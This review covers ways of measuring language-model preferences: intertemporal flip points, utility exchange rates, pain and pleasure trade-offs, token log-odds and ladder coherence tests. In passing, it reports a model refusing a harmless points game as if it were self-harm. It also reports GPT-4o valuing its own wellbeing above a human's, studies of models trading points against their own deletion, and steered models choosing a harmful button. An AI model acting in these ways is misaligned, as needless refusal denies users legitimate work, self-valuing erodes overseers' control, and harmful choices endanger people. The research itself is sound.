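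Asking a model why it switched is a poor substitute for searching for the boundary. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model was given a list of choices between a shrinking sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It switched to the later payment when the earlier sum fell from 17 cents to 16. It explained that the 4-cent difference now outweighed the benefit of earlier payment, and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. This restates where the switch happened without explaining why 4 cents were enough and 3 were not.

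### Whether the boundaries fit one rule

The gap between the models' discount rates and the items' theoretical indifference points doesn't measure consistency. The second argument for incoherence relies on this gap, which is often a factor of 100 to 400. But an item's indifference point is only the discount rate, k, at which its two original sums are equally good. These values range from 0.00016 to 0.25, so no chooser could match them all. The average heroin user in the human study, with a k of 0.025, would differ from the lowest values by a factor of about 160.

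Comparing a model's boundaries with each other is more informative. In direct answers with the default persona, Qwen3-4B's k has a median of 0.018 across items and a maximum of 0.657. Someone who discounted hyperbolically would have the same k on every item, apart from rounding, so a hyperbola with a single k doesn't describe this model.

That still doesn't show that the model has no coherent preferences. The doubling model follows one simple rule without exception, yet across the questionnaire's 27 delays its flips give values of k from 0.005 to 0.143, with a median of 0.016 and a mean of 0.039, more than twice the median.

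A researcher can avoid this problem by looking at the flips before converting them to k. One way is to plot the premium at each flip against the delay. The premium is the extra money for waiting as a share of the sum offered today, so $62 later against $31 today is a premium of 100%. A hyperbolic discounter's flips lie on a straight line that starts at zero and rises with slope k, while the doubling model's flips lie on a flat line at 100%. There would be much more reason to call a model incoherent if its flips followed no pattern.

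Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran a related analysis on the same two sizes of Qwen3. They offered many pairs of sums at delays of up to 180 days, and repeated the pairs with the options in random order. They then modelled the probability of waiting as:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and converts zero into 50%. The boundary is therefore the line where the expression in brackets equals zero. If longer delays make a model less likely to wait (b₁ is negative) and larger premiums make it more likely (b₂ is positive), the line slopes upwards.

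The line for Qwen3-8B did slope upwards, but the line for Qwen3-4B with its built-in thinking mode on sloped downwards, meaning that it needed a smaller premium to wait longer. Qwen3-4B has a boundary at each delay, but the boundary moves in the wrong direction as the delay grows, and averaging k across items could hide this. Thinking also shifted the boundary in Qwen3-8B, which supports the finding of Rios-Sialer and colleagues that a boundary depends on how a model answers as well as on the model itself.

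### Trials without a boundary

In six of the eight conditions, more than half of the items have no boundary. How the analysis treats these items affects the results more than how precisely the search locates the boundaries in the other items.

The cap accounts for some of them. When the later sum can't exceed 20 times the sum now, the largest measurable discount rate is:

k = (20 − 1)/D = 19/D

This limit is 2.7 for a delay of 7 days, but 0.10 for the questionnaire's longest delay, 186 days. On the 12 items with delays over 76 days, it is lower than 0.25, the highest k that the questionnaire tests. A person with a steady k of 0.25 would have no boundary on any of these items, even though their choices would be consistent.

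For this reason, the search nearly missed the flip at $925. The flip gives a value of 0.117, just under the limit of 0.119 at 160 days. If it had come $16 higher, the search would have recorded no boundary. This value is also the median of its condition. Based on the table, the other two values are about 0.05 and 0.51, so without this flip the median would have been about 0.28.

A researcher can fix this by choosing the highest k to measure and setting each item's cap high enough to reach it. Measuring k up to 1 at a delay of 160 days requires a cap of 161 times the immediate sum, so an item offering $47 now needs a cap of $7,567. Sums that large cause a different problem, since each extra dollar may matter less to the chooser.

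Lowering the immediate sum avoids this problem. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* describes such a search with people, who might first choose between €200 now and €400 in a month. Someone who always takes the immediate sum would be offered €200, €100, €50, €25, €12.50 and then €6.25. By the sixth question, the later sum is 64 times the immediate one, and no offer has exceeded €400.

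A wider range doesn't guarantee a flip either. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* uses later sums of up to 100 times the immediate sum. The researchers steered Qwen3-32B towards short-term answers by adding a pattern to its internal activations. At a delay of ten years, the steered model always took the immediate money, so the estimate of its flip point stayed at 100, the top of the range.

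#### Averages that leave out the refusals

The mean k in the table covers only the trials with a boundary, so it leaves out the most impatient choices. Suppose three items with a delay of 160 days give k values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, for a mean of 0.06. Each true value then rises by half, to 0.03, 0.075 and 0.165. The last is now above the limit of 0.119, so the search finds no boundary there. The mean falls to 0.0525 because it includes only the other two items, even though the model has become less patient on all three.

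This may have happened with Qwen3-4B. When it reasoned with the default persona, its mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043, as it would if the model had become more patient, but it also lost 16 boundaries, and its written reasoning kept favouring the immediate money. A model that refused every offer up to the cap would have no measured mean, though its true mean would have to be above 0.74, the average limit on the 27 items.

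Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the number of boundaries next to the mean, so a careful reader can spot the problem. It would be better to keep each refusal in the analysis, recorded as "k is above 19/D". Medical statisticians do something similar with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They keep those patients in the analysis and record that they survived beyond a certain date.

Replacing a missing value with the cap does not solve the problem, because the average then depends on where the grid ends. Cedro and colleagues correctly report that Mixtral 8x22B's price for a painful shock was above €1,000 and its price for a 60-minute wait for food was below €0.10. But their average for the model, €252.72, treats both limits as exact prices. If the grid had gone up to €10,000 and Mixtral had still refused, the average would have been about €2,500. They also rank the models within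 each scenario, and those ranks would stay the same.

He and colleagues face this problem at both ends of their range. They offered between $1 and $25 and set any estimate outside that range to the nearest limit. Under one of three phrasings, Mistral-Large-3's estimate was $25 for all 193 countries, which makes it look as if country had no effect. GLM-5.2's average for African countries was $1.10, close to the lower limit, so its true gap between Europe and Africa could be larger than reported. He and colleagues warn that the limits may distort their estimates.

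#### Refusing every sum, or accepting every sum

A trial has no boundary if the model always chooses the sum now or always answers LATER. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe such a trial as one in which the model never flips, even when the later sum is 20 times the sum now, and interpret it as extreme present bias. But the questionnaire scores suggest that Qwen3-8B often answered LATER throughout a trial.

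Respondents with a low k mostly answer "later" on the questionnaire. *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* reports a correlation of −0.98 between the proportion of "later" answers on the full questionnaire and the logarithm of k.

With the default persona, Qwen3-8B had a k of 0.0016, which predicts "later" on 18 of the 27 items. Its answers fit this prediction on 25 items (93% consistency), so it chose "later" on at least 16 and "now" on at most 11. Yet the search found no boundary on 19 items, which means that on at least eight of those the model had already agreed to wait for the original sum.

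Those eight trials would count as refusals of 20 times the money only if the model accepted a modest later sum and then rejected a far larger one. That would violate monotonicity and be a different failure from present bias. The model more likely answered LATER all the way down to the bottom of the range.

The reasoning condition with the heroin persona gives even stronger evidence. Qwen3-8B chose "later" on 22 original items there but had 14 trials without a boundary, so at least nine of the 14 can't be ordinary impatience. On one item it chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 immediately, and described this as impulse control. If the search never lowers the delayed amount below the immediate one, it can't find a boundary for a model that waits even when the two are equal.

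This also weakens the claim that reasoning had opposite effects on patience in the two models. The count doesn't show whether the extra boundaries in Qwen3-8B come from trials in which it used to refuse everything or from trials in which it used to accept everything.

This problem takes little work to fix. The researcher asks about both ends of the range and records whether the model always took the money now, always waited, or flipped. The range should also include delayed sums smaller than the immediate one, such as $40 in 117 days against $54 today. A model that waits even for less money has a negative k, so calling it impatient would be backwards.

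### More than one flip

A halving search assumes monotonicity. In the reconstruction of the $47 item above, the first question is about $493, and the model's refusal removes every sum between $47 and $493 from the search. If the model would have accepted $100, the search would miss it.

Cedro and colleagues found such reversals in some models. Most of the models they tested had sharp boundaries and accepted every offer above a certain amount, but some refused rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 even though they accepted smaller ones. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek-V3 in the appointment scenario and for Llama 3.3 when the user was waiting for food.

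DeepSeek-V3's price for a 60-minute wait was about €1.82. If it accepts €9 and €11 but refuses €10, it has three flips below €20. A halving search would probably never test €10 and would report only one boundary. A search capped at €1,000 could make a worse mistake if the model refused exactly €1,000, because it would record no boundary and classify the model as unwilling to wait at any price.

Cedro and colleagues fit a curve, which also assumes that acceptance rises steadily with the reward and produces one price however many flips there are. But they tested the whole grid, so the exceptions are visible in their data.

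*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* handles reversals by averaging. For each delay, the researchers consider later sums from 1 to 100 times the immediate sum and calculate the share of that range, on a logarithmic scale, in which the model takes the immediate sum. They then convert that share into an equivalent flip point. Without steering, Qwen3-32B's flip point averaged 2.67 times the immediate sum. Steering raised the average to 8.34 or lowered it to 1.12, depending on the direction.

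The average always exists, but a single reversal can change it a lot. The grid tests multiples of 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100. If a model refuses everything up to 2 and accepts everything from 5 upwards, the method puts its flip at 3.2. If the model also refuses at 10, the estimate jumps to 14.1, because 10 is far from its neighbours on the grid and so represents a large part of the scale. The new estimate doesn't mark the model's first flip or its later ones.

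A better repair combines a grid with a search. The researcher first asks about a dozen or so sums across the range, including round numbers, then searches within every interval where the answer changes. The report should give the number and positions of the flips. Tak and colleagues use a similar check for gambles. They offer a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, raise the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and lower the model's score if it switches more than once. Ladders allow the same check for options that have no price.

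### People have not taken the same test

Rios-Sialer and colleagues contrast the models' erratic boundaries with human consistency rates above 90%. Those rates come from the questionnaire, the only test that both people and models took. The two human groups were 94% and 96% consistent on it, and the models were between 85% and 93% consistent, so the difference is small. Kirby and colleagues never gave people the search, so nobody knows how consistent people would be in it.

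People's flips might not fit a single k either. Few people could readily say whether they would give up $47 today for $924 in 160 days but not for $900. But probably very few would choose $31 today over $620 in a week. Absurd refusals like that are therefore stronger evidence that models differ from people than the variation in k is.

To fix this, researchers can give people and models the same search, with the same range, cap and wording. Psychologists already use similar procedures. In the brain-stimulation study, participants answered six adaptive questions at each delay and had up to five seconds for each question. *Pavlovian impatience* is closer to the design of Rios-Sialer and colleagues, because its participants completed the MCQ-27 as the first of two stages in finding a pair of rewards they valued equally. Models could go through both stages too.

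Such a study would also show whether a gap between the two methods is specific to models. *Addictive use of digital devices in young children* reports that the MCQ-27 gives results similar to those of longer instruments when people take it. If people's flip points also agreed with their questionnaire scores, the sevenfold gap between Qwen3-4B's questionnaire k of 0.0025 and its median boundary of 0.018 would be good evidence that the model's preferences are less stable than people's. If people showed a similar gap, the search would be the more likely cause.

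## Other ways to locate the switch: exchange rates, pain scales and token probabilities

The search method could itself cause a gap between questionnaire scores and flip points, so researchers need other ways to estimate where a model switches. They have calculated the switch point from comparisons between many outcomes, looked for it on a scale of described pain, and read it from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers.

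### Exchange rates from fitted utilities

An exchange rate is how much of one good a model treats as worth a given amount of another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated exchange rates between human lives in different countries, and between the wellbeing of people and of AI systems. They did not raise an amount until the model's answer flipped. Instead, they calculated where it should flip:

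1. Describe each outcome as an amount of a good, "N units of X", for several goods and amounts.
2. Show the model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer.
3. Ask each question ten times, then swap the order of the outcomes and ask again.
4. Give each outcome a utility that predicts how often the model picks it.
5. Fit a curve to the utilities of each good, and find the amounts at which two curves are equally high.

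The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the chooser considers it. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts any number into a probability, and zero into 50%. If the average is 1.0 for x and 0.5 for the other option, and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

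The curve for each good is:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of one unit, and a is how quickly utility rises with the amount. On this curve, going from 10 units to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. Mazeika and colleagues leave out any good that fits its curve badly (mean squared error above 0.05).

To find how many units of X are worth one unit of Y, the researcher sets the two utilities equal:

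a ln N + b(X) = b(Y)

N = e^((b(Y) − b(X))/a)

Suppose a is 0.1 for X, one unit of X has a utility of 0.50, and one unit of Y has a utility of 0.73. The gap is 0.23, which divided by a gives 2.3, so N is e^2.3, or about 10. The model should be indifferent between about ten units of X and one of Y.

By this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They argue that such rates only show up in a large set of comparisons, because the model's answers to direct questions may contradict them.

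#### How a small error becomes a large one

The ratio depends exponentially on the utility gap, so it magnifies errors in the utilities. If the gap in the example were 0.33 instead of 0.23, one unit of Y would be worth 27 units of X, and if it were 0.13, fewer than four. Either change is an error of 0.1, which is less than 2% of the fitted utilities' range of about −3 to 3. An error of δ in the gap multiplies the ratio by e^(δ/a), so the problem is worst for goods whose utility barely rises with the amount.

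A large ratio can also come from a weak preference. The same numbers give a ratio of ten to one, but if each outcome has a spread of 0.5, a model offered one unit of X or one of Y would pick Y only 63% of the time.

To test whether the utilities are robust, Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, phrasing, option labels and sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into picking each token). The utilities stayed highly correlated, above 0.99 for temperature. But even a correlation of 0.99 allows large changes in an exchange rate. If two sets of utilities each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.99, an item's utility typically differs by 0.14 between them. A change of that size in the gap between X and Y would multiply or divide their exchange rate by four.

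The exchange rate may vary with quantity. If a were 0.12 for Y and 0.1 for X, one unit of Y would be worth 10 units of X, but 100 units of Y would be worth about 2,500 units of X, or 25 each.

An exchange rate also means little if the utilities don't predict the model's choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked six models to choose between pairs of gambles and fitted a wide range of standard utility functions to each model's answers. The best function predicted 94% of new choices by an instruction-tuned Llama model, but only 60% of those by a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All six models had been rated "Average" on a 13-item risk questionnaire. The fitted functions therefore revealed differences that the questionnaire missed, but a function with 60% accuracy is weak evidence of how the model chooses.

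Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improves as models get larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence for any particular ratio, because good overall accuracy can hide errors on the close comparisons that determine it. If the estimated ratio is ten units of X to one of Y, a direct check would be to offer the model that choice and see whether it picks each option about half the time.

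The method needs many questions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared every pair of 144 scenarios ten times, which took 102,960 calls to the model. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the number of questions by choosing pairs as they go, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. Like a boundary search, this concentrates the questions where the answer is least certain.

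To measure patience, Mazeika and colleagues used a fixed grid of choices instead. The model chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and they used an S-shaped curve to find the indifference point at each delay. GPT-4o's indifference points followed a hyperbola closely, and the hyperbola fitted better in more capable models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found much more scattered boundaries in two small Qwen3 models. However, Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent discount curves from the main analysis, so their result describes only models that passed a consistency test.

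### Points against pain

Some options have neither a price nor a natural unit. A researcher can still look for a flip with a ladder, a set of versions of one statement that differ in a single property and are ordered from least to most desirable. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), an early study of nine models, built ladders of described pain and pleasure.

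In their game, the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points, with the goal of maximising points. In the pain version, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". Its intensity is either a number from 1 to 10 or one of eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The flip is the intensity at which the model gives up a point to avoid the pain. In the pleasure version, the model gives up a point to gain pleasure by choosing 2.

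Keeling and colleagues collected 50 answers at each intensity x and fitted a curve to the probability of choosing 3:

P(3) = 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

This probability is 50% when x = −β₀/β₁, which is the estimated switch point. β₁ measures how abrupt the switch is. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the numerical pain scale, β₁ was −2.79, so each extra point of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 to about 6% of their previous value.

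Four of the nine models switched their choices on at least one scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, so their switch points, if they had any, were below the mildest pain offered. Command R+ began avoiding pain as it became more intense, but went back to choosing 3, the painful option, when the pain was "excruciating". GPT-4o gave up points for more intense pleasure until the pleasure was "exhilarating", when its answers split about evenly. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model ranks intensities in the same order as people do.

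Refusals cause another problem because Keeling and colleagues counted a refusal to play as not choosing 3, the same as avoiding pain. Claude 3 Opus refused most of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", saying it wouldn't encourage self-harm. Safety training could therefore produce what looks like a switch. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which extends the experiment beyond pain and pleasure, warns that models may also rely on the everyday meaning of those words or just compare intensity levels.

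#### Tracing the choice inside a model

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) studied how a model arrives at these choices by giving the same game to Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google. It almost never accepted pain, choosing 3 in only two of 897 usable answers. It gave up a point for pleasure, by choosing 2, in 486 of 497 answers when a number described the pleasure, but in only one of 400 when words described it.

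Bianco and Shiller then measured the choice through the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. Subtracting the logit of "3" from the logit of "2" gives a margin that is positive when the model favours 2. They also found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates pain prompts from pleasure prompts, and pushed the activations both ways along it. The average margin started at 1.25, and the largest push lowered it to −0.94, meaning that the model then favoured 3 on average.

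This shows that the direction can influence the choice, but not that the model normally relies on it. Small pushes had almost no effect, and very large ones may put the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. Removing the direction at one late layer lowered the margin only from 1.25 to 1.125. At five of the six layers Bianco and Shiller compared, pushing towards pain moved the model towards 3, the painful option, and at three of those five it ended up favouring 3. This is hard to interpret as pain avoidance. Bianco and Shiller attribute the small effects to a mechanism spread over many components, and do not treat any of their results as evidence that the model feels pain.

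Whether an internal change's effect looks specific to pain can also depend on the alternative the model is offered. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examines experiments in which researchers added a "pain direction" to models choosing between a harmful button and an alternative. When the alternative turned on a desk lamp, the pain direction produced harmful choices more often than a "sadness direction" did, by 13 to 68 percentage points. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the gap nearly disappeared in two of four configurations, and in one of those the rates were 56.2% and 55.9%.

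### Reading the answer probabilities

If the researcher can read the probabilities of the answer tokens, a single question shows both which option the model favours and how strongly. The usual measure is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(P(LATER)/P(NOW))

The log-odds are positive when LATER is more probable than NOW and negative when it is less probable, so the boundary is the sum of money at which the log-odds cross zero.

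Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, connect this measure to economic theory. A model with logits u and temperature τ gives each token a probability proportional to e^(u/τ), so for two options A and B:

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (u(A) − u(B))/τ

Economists use the same formula to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of logits. They have to infer those utilities from what people choose, whereas anyone can read the logits of an open model. In both cases, temperature changes how random the choices are without moving the boundary, because a difference of zero between two options' logits or utilities stays zero at any temperature.

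Suppose a model chooses between $31 today and a larger sum in a week. Its log-odds of answering LATER are −0.4 when the larger sum is $60 and 0.6 when it is $70. They rise by 0.1 per dollar, so they cross zero at about $64.

The slope distinguishes a near-tie from an abrupt jump. If the log-odds rise by 0.01 per dollar, the probability of LATER is 49.8% at $63 and 50.2% at $65. If they rise by 2 per dollar, the probability is 12% at $63 and 88% at $65. Under greedy decoding, a halving search would find the flip in the same place in both cases.

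A researcher can also use the slope to estimate how far a question is from the boundary. If the log-odds are 2 at $84 and the slope is 0.1 per dollar, the boundary is about $20 lower.

The method works best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the written argument usually determines the answer before the model reaches NOW or LATER, and the log-odds at that point measure only how strongly the model follows its own argument. Qwen3-4B's flip between $924 and $925 came after written reasoning. To find out whether it was a near-tie, a researcher would have to sample the model's reasoning many times at each amount and count the answers.

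#### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster applied the method to twelve models that answered without reasoning. They read the logits of the seven open models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces didn't provide token probabilities, so they estimated the risk preferences of the five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, from repeated answers. This took up to 16,000 answers per model, compared with 1,360 single readings for each open model.

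Each question offered two portfolios, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of risk. The researchers assumed that the model values a portfolio at:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A positive β means the model is risk averse. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. If the alternative had a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, Qwen3-8B would switch to a portfolio with a standard deviation of 20% once that portfolio's return passed about 6.0%. Ministral would switch only above 9.1%.

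To check whether the method could recover a known preference, they also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a β of 0.0045, then measured 0.00456 on new questions. This is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that models without this training have an equally definite β.

The models' slopes differed far more than their risk aversion. An extra unit of V, equivalent to one percentage point of return, raised the log-odds by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. One unit past the boundary, Gemma 4 would choose the better portfolio 81% of the time and Llama 51%.

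#### Where the preferences fail

Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both, and most had few or no cycles in their rankings. But the models failed two invariance tests, which check whether preferences stay the same when something irrelevant to the choice changes.

One test offered the same portfolio as both A and B, so the two labels should have been equally probable, but most models strongly favoured one. This is an order effect, a change of answer caused only by the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick. They found that averaging over both orders made their utility estimates more accurate.

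Results from the seven open models partly support that interpretation. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had equal estimated value. But boundary searches rely on close choices. In Qwen3-14B, the average effect of position was equivalent to about 2.2 percentage points of return, so a search that always listed the options in the same order could misplace the flip by that much. Buchanan and Foster asked every question in both orders and used half the difference between the two log-odds, which cancels any constant bias towards one label.

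The other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals. This shouldn't affect the odds of choosing one original over the other, but it did in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Those scores make Llama look far more stable than it is. The index is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in log-odds, so Llama scores high because its log-odds hardly respond to anything. If each average score is treated as a single comparison, the useless option changes the log-odds by about 2.7 for Gemma 4 and 0.16 for Llama. Dividing these changes by the slopes gives boundary shifts equivalent to 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama.

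A shallow slope also makes the estimate of β sensitive to how the prompt is presented. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a more compact format, Llama's β fell by a factor of 60, from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. A boundary estimate is therefore much more trustworthy when the researcher can show that the log-odds cross zero steeply.

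### Choosing a method

The pain and pleasure tasks are fixed grids with intensities in place of sums of money. That leaves four methods to compare.

| Method | Number of questions | Main assumptions | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving search | About 10 per boundary | The choice flips only once in the range, and each answer is reliable | Answers only | Misses extra flips, and can't recover from a stray answer |
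| Fixed grid | Often hundreds per boundary, such as 100 sums with 5 answers each | The range contains the boundary, and a smooth curve describes the answers | Answers only | The boundary lies outside the range, or the curve hides a reversal |
| Fitted utilities | Thousands or more, such as 102,960 for every pair of 144 outcomes | One utility per outcome predicts the choices, and utility rises with the logarithm of the amount | Answers only | A small error in utility becomes a large error in the exchange rate |
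| Token probabilities | As few as 4 per boundary: 2 sums in both orders | The next token expresses the choice, and the log-odds change steadily between sums | Logits or token probabilities | Position shifts the crossing, or written reasoning settles the answer first |

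## Whether a model has a single boundary

All four methods can return a number even if the model's choices don't come from a stable valuation. A sceptic can therefore accept that every flip point and exchange rate correctly records what a model chose, and still deny that it shows what the model values.

### Why a good fit proves so little

A model that always picks the option with the longer description makes transitive choices. A researcher can therefore assign the options utilities that predict every choice, but those utilities only measure length. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, object more generally that researchers can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices, so a good fit is weak evidence of coherent values.

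A researcher who is free to redescribe the options can fit utilities even to choices that form a cycle. Suppose a model picks a mug over a pen, the pen over a notebook and the notebook over the mug. If the researcher describes each option together with its alternative, "the mug when the alternative is a pen" and "the mug when the alternative is a notebook" become different outcomes. Each outcome then appears in only one choice and the contradiction disappears, but the resulting utilities can't be used to predict any other choice.

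Philosophers have long debated what utility functions represent in people. Representation theorems show that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that we can't use these theorems to establish what the agent's beliefs and utilities are.

Predicting new choices is a harder test than fitting old ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religion, animals, countries and policy, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. This result rules out random answers but not the length rule, which would score 100% because the new choices only pair familiar outcomes in new ways.

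A halving search can return a flip point even when the model has no single boundary. If a coin flip decided every answer, a search over a range of $512 would still end at a one-dollar interval after nine questions. Repeating the search would reveal the randomness, because the interval would change each time, but it wouldn't reveal an arbitrary rule under greedy decoding, which gives the same interval every time.

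A fitted curve can also hide inconsistent choices. *Beyond Mimicry* used the points game from the pain experiments, but replaced pain with outcomes such as deletion, reduced computing power or free time. Eight models played six versions, giving 48 combinations. The fitted curves showed a significant effect of intensity in 23 combinations and a switch point within the 0–10 scale in 15. But based on the shapes of the raw curves, the paper classed 22 of the 48 as unstable, and only five met its standard for a coherent trade-off. The classification is harsh, since one stray answer in 50 can make a rising curve count as unstable. Even so, the formula produced switch points as high as 68.83 on a scale that stops at 10.

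### Improving an option and asking again

Ajayi and colleagues changed the options to distinguish a stable valuation from a mere fit. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of whatever makes A desirable. If it picks A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers started from the 510 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used to fit utilities. They removed outcomes with no clear direction of improvement, such as jobs and films, and all-or-nothing events, such as abolishing the US Electoral College. They also removed outcomes that differ only in quantity, including every plain sum of money from $1 to $100 million, so the test leaves out the type of option that most boundary searches vary.

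Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each remaining statement into a seven-step ladder. The original statement is step 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. People reviewed the ladders and sent 35 back for revision, and 146 went forward to an audit. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation by the lab behind the study, gives an example about ten minutes of a person's life:

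1. A faint flicker of contentment
2. A slight pleasantness
3. A mild, low-key happiness
4. Happiness
5. A notably strong happiness
6. Happiness equal to the happiest moment of their life
7. Happiness beyond anything they have felt before, with laughter or tears

#### The audit

Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 ladders in three ways:

- It compared every pair of steps in both orders, 42 comparisons per ladder. A ladder passed if at least 95% of the answers matched its intended order, and 123 did.
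- It judged ten times whether each step up was a legitimate improvement in the stated property. The researchers dropped 22 ladders and kept 124.
- It put all seven steps, shuffled and unlabelled, in order. A ladder passed only if the order was exactly right, and 109 did.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks, but the second check was lenient. Under its statistical thresholds, a step counted as clean only if at least nine of its ten verdicts were favorable, and as seriously suspect only if all ten were unfavorable. A ladder failed only if four or more of its six steps were seriously suspect. Only nine of the 146 ladders had six clean steps. Another 115 were "inconclusive" but passed, because Ajayi and colleagues wanted strong evidence of a fault before removing a ladder. At least 91 of the final 100 therefore contain a step that wasn't rated clean.

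#### The choices and the four measures

Each model then compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. It judged each pair 20 times at temperature 0 (in effect, greedy decoding), ten times in each order, for a total of 4,200 answers per ladder and about 420,000 per model.

For one ladder and one outside statement, the results form a curve of seven win rates, each the share of answers in which the model chose the ladder step. Each model has 3,000 such curves. Ajayi and colleagues analysed them with four measures:

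- Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall. The curve 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes. If the fifth value were 48%, the curve would fail.
- Isotonic fit (R²) measures how closely a curve that never reverses direction can match the win rates. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a small dip costs little. The measure uses the better of a rising and a falling curve, so a steady fall also scores 1.
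- The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether the 20 answers at each step show a statistically significant upward trend.
- Held-out prediction fits a regression to 80% of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The regression uses the step number and the identity of the outside statement:

P(chooses the ladder step) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ)

t is the step number, β is the effect of moving up a step, and γ allows for some outside statements being harder to beat than others. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a random answer that picked the ladder step than to a random one that didn't. To measure how much the step number contributes, the researchers shuffled the step numbers 200 times and refitted the regression each time.

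### Good rankings, uneven curves

The models ranked the steps of a ladder well when comparing two steps directly, but their choices between a step and a statement from outside the ladder were much less orderly. The table also shows how many of the 100 ladders each model ranked without error in direct comparisons.

| Model | Reasoning | Direct accuracy | Ladders with no direct errors | Monotone curves | Curves with a rising trend |
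|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 72 | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6% | 63 | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 74 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 79 | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2% | 20 | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7% | 47 | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5% | 49 | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9% | 34 | 60.0% | 81.5% |
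| Mistral Small | on | 98.9% | 68 | 59.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 85 | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8% | 12 | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 64 | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 56 | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 70 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 24 | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | – | – | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Average | | 97.3% | 54 | 59.5% | 77.2% |

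The other two measures were high. Isotonic fit averaged 0.932, and held-out AUC averaged 0.918, compared with 0.664 after shuffling. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the quality of an option but lack the full ordering that coherent values require.

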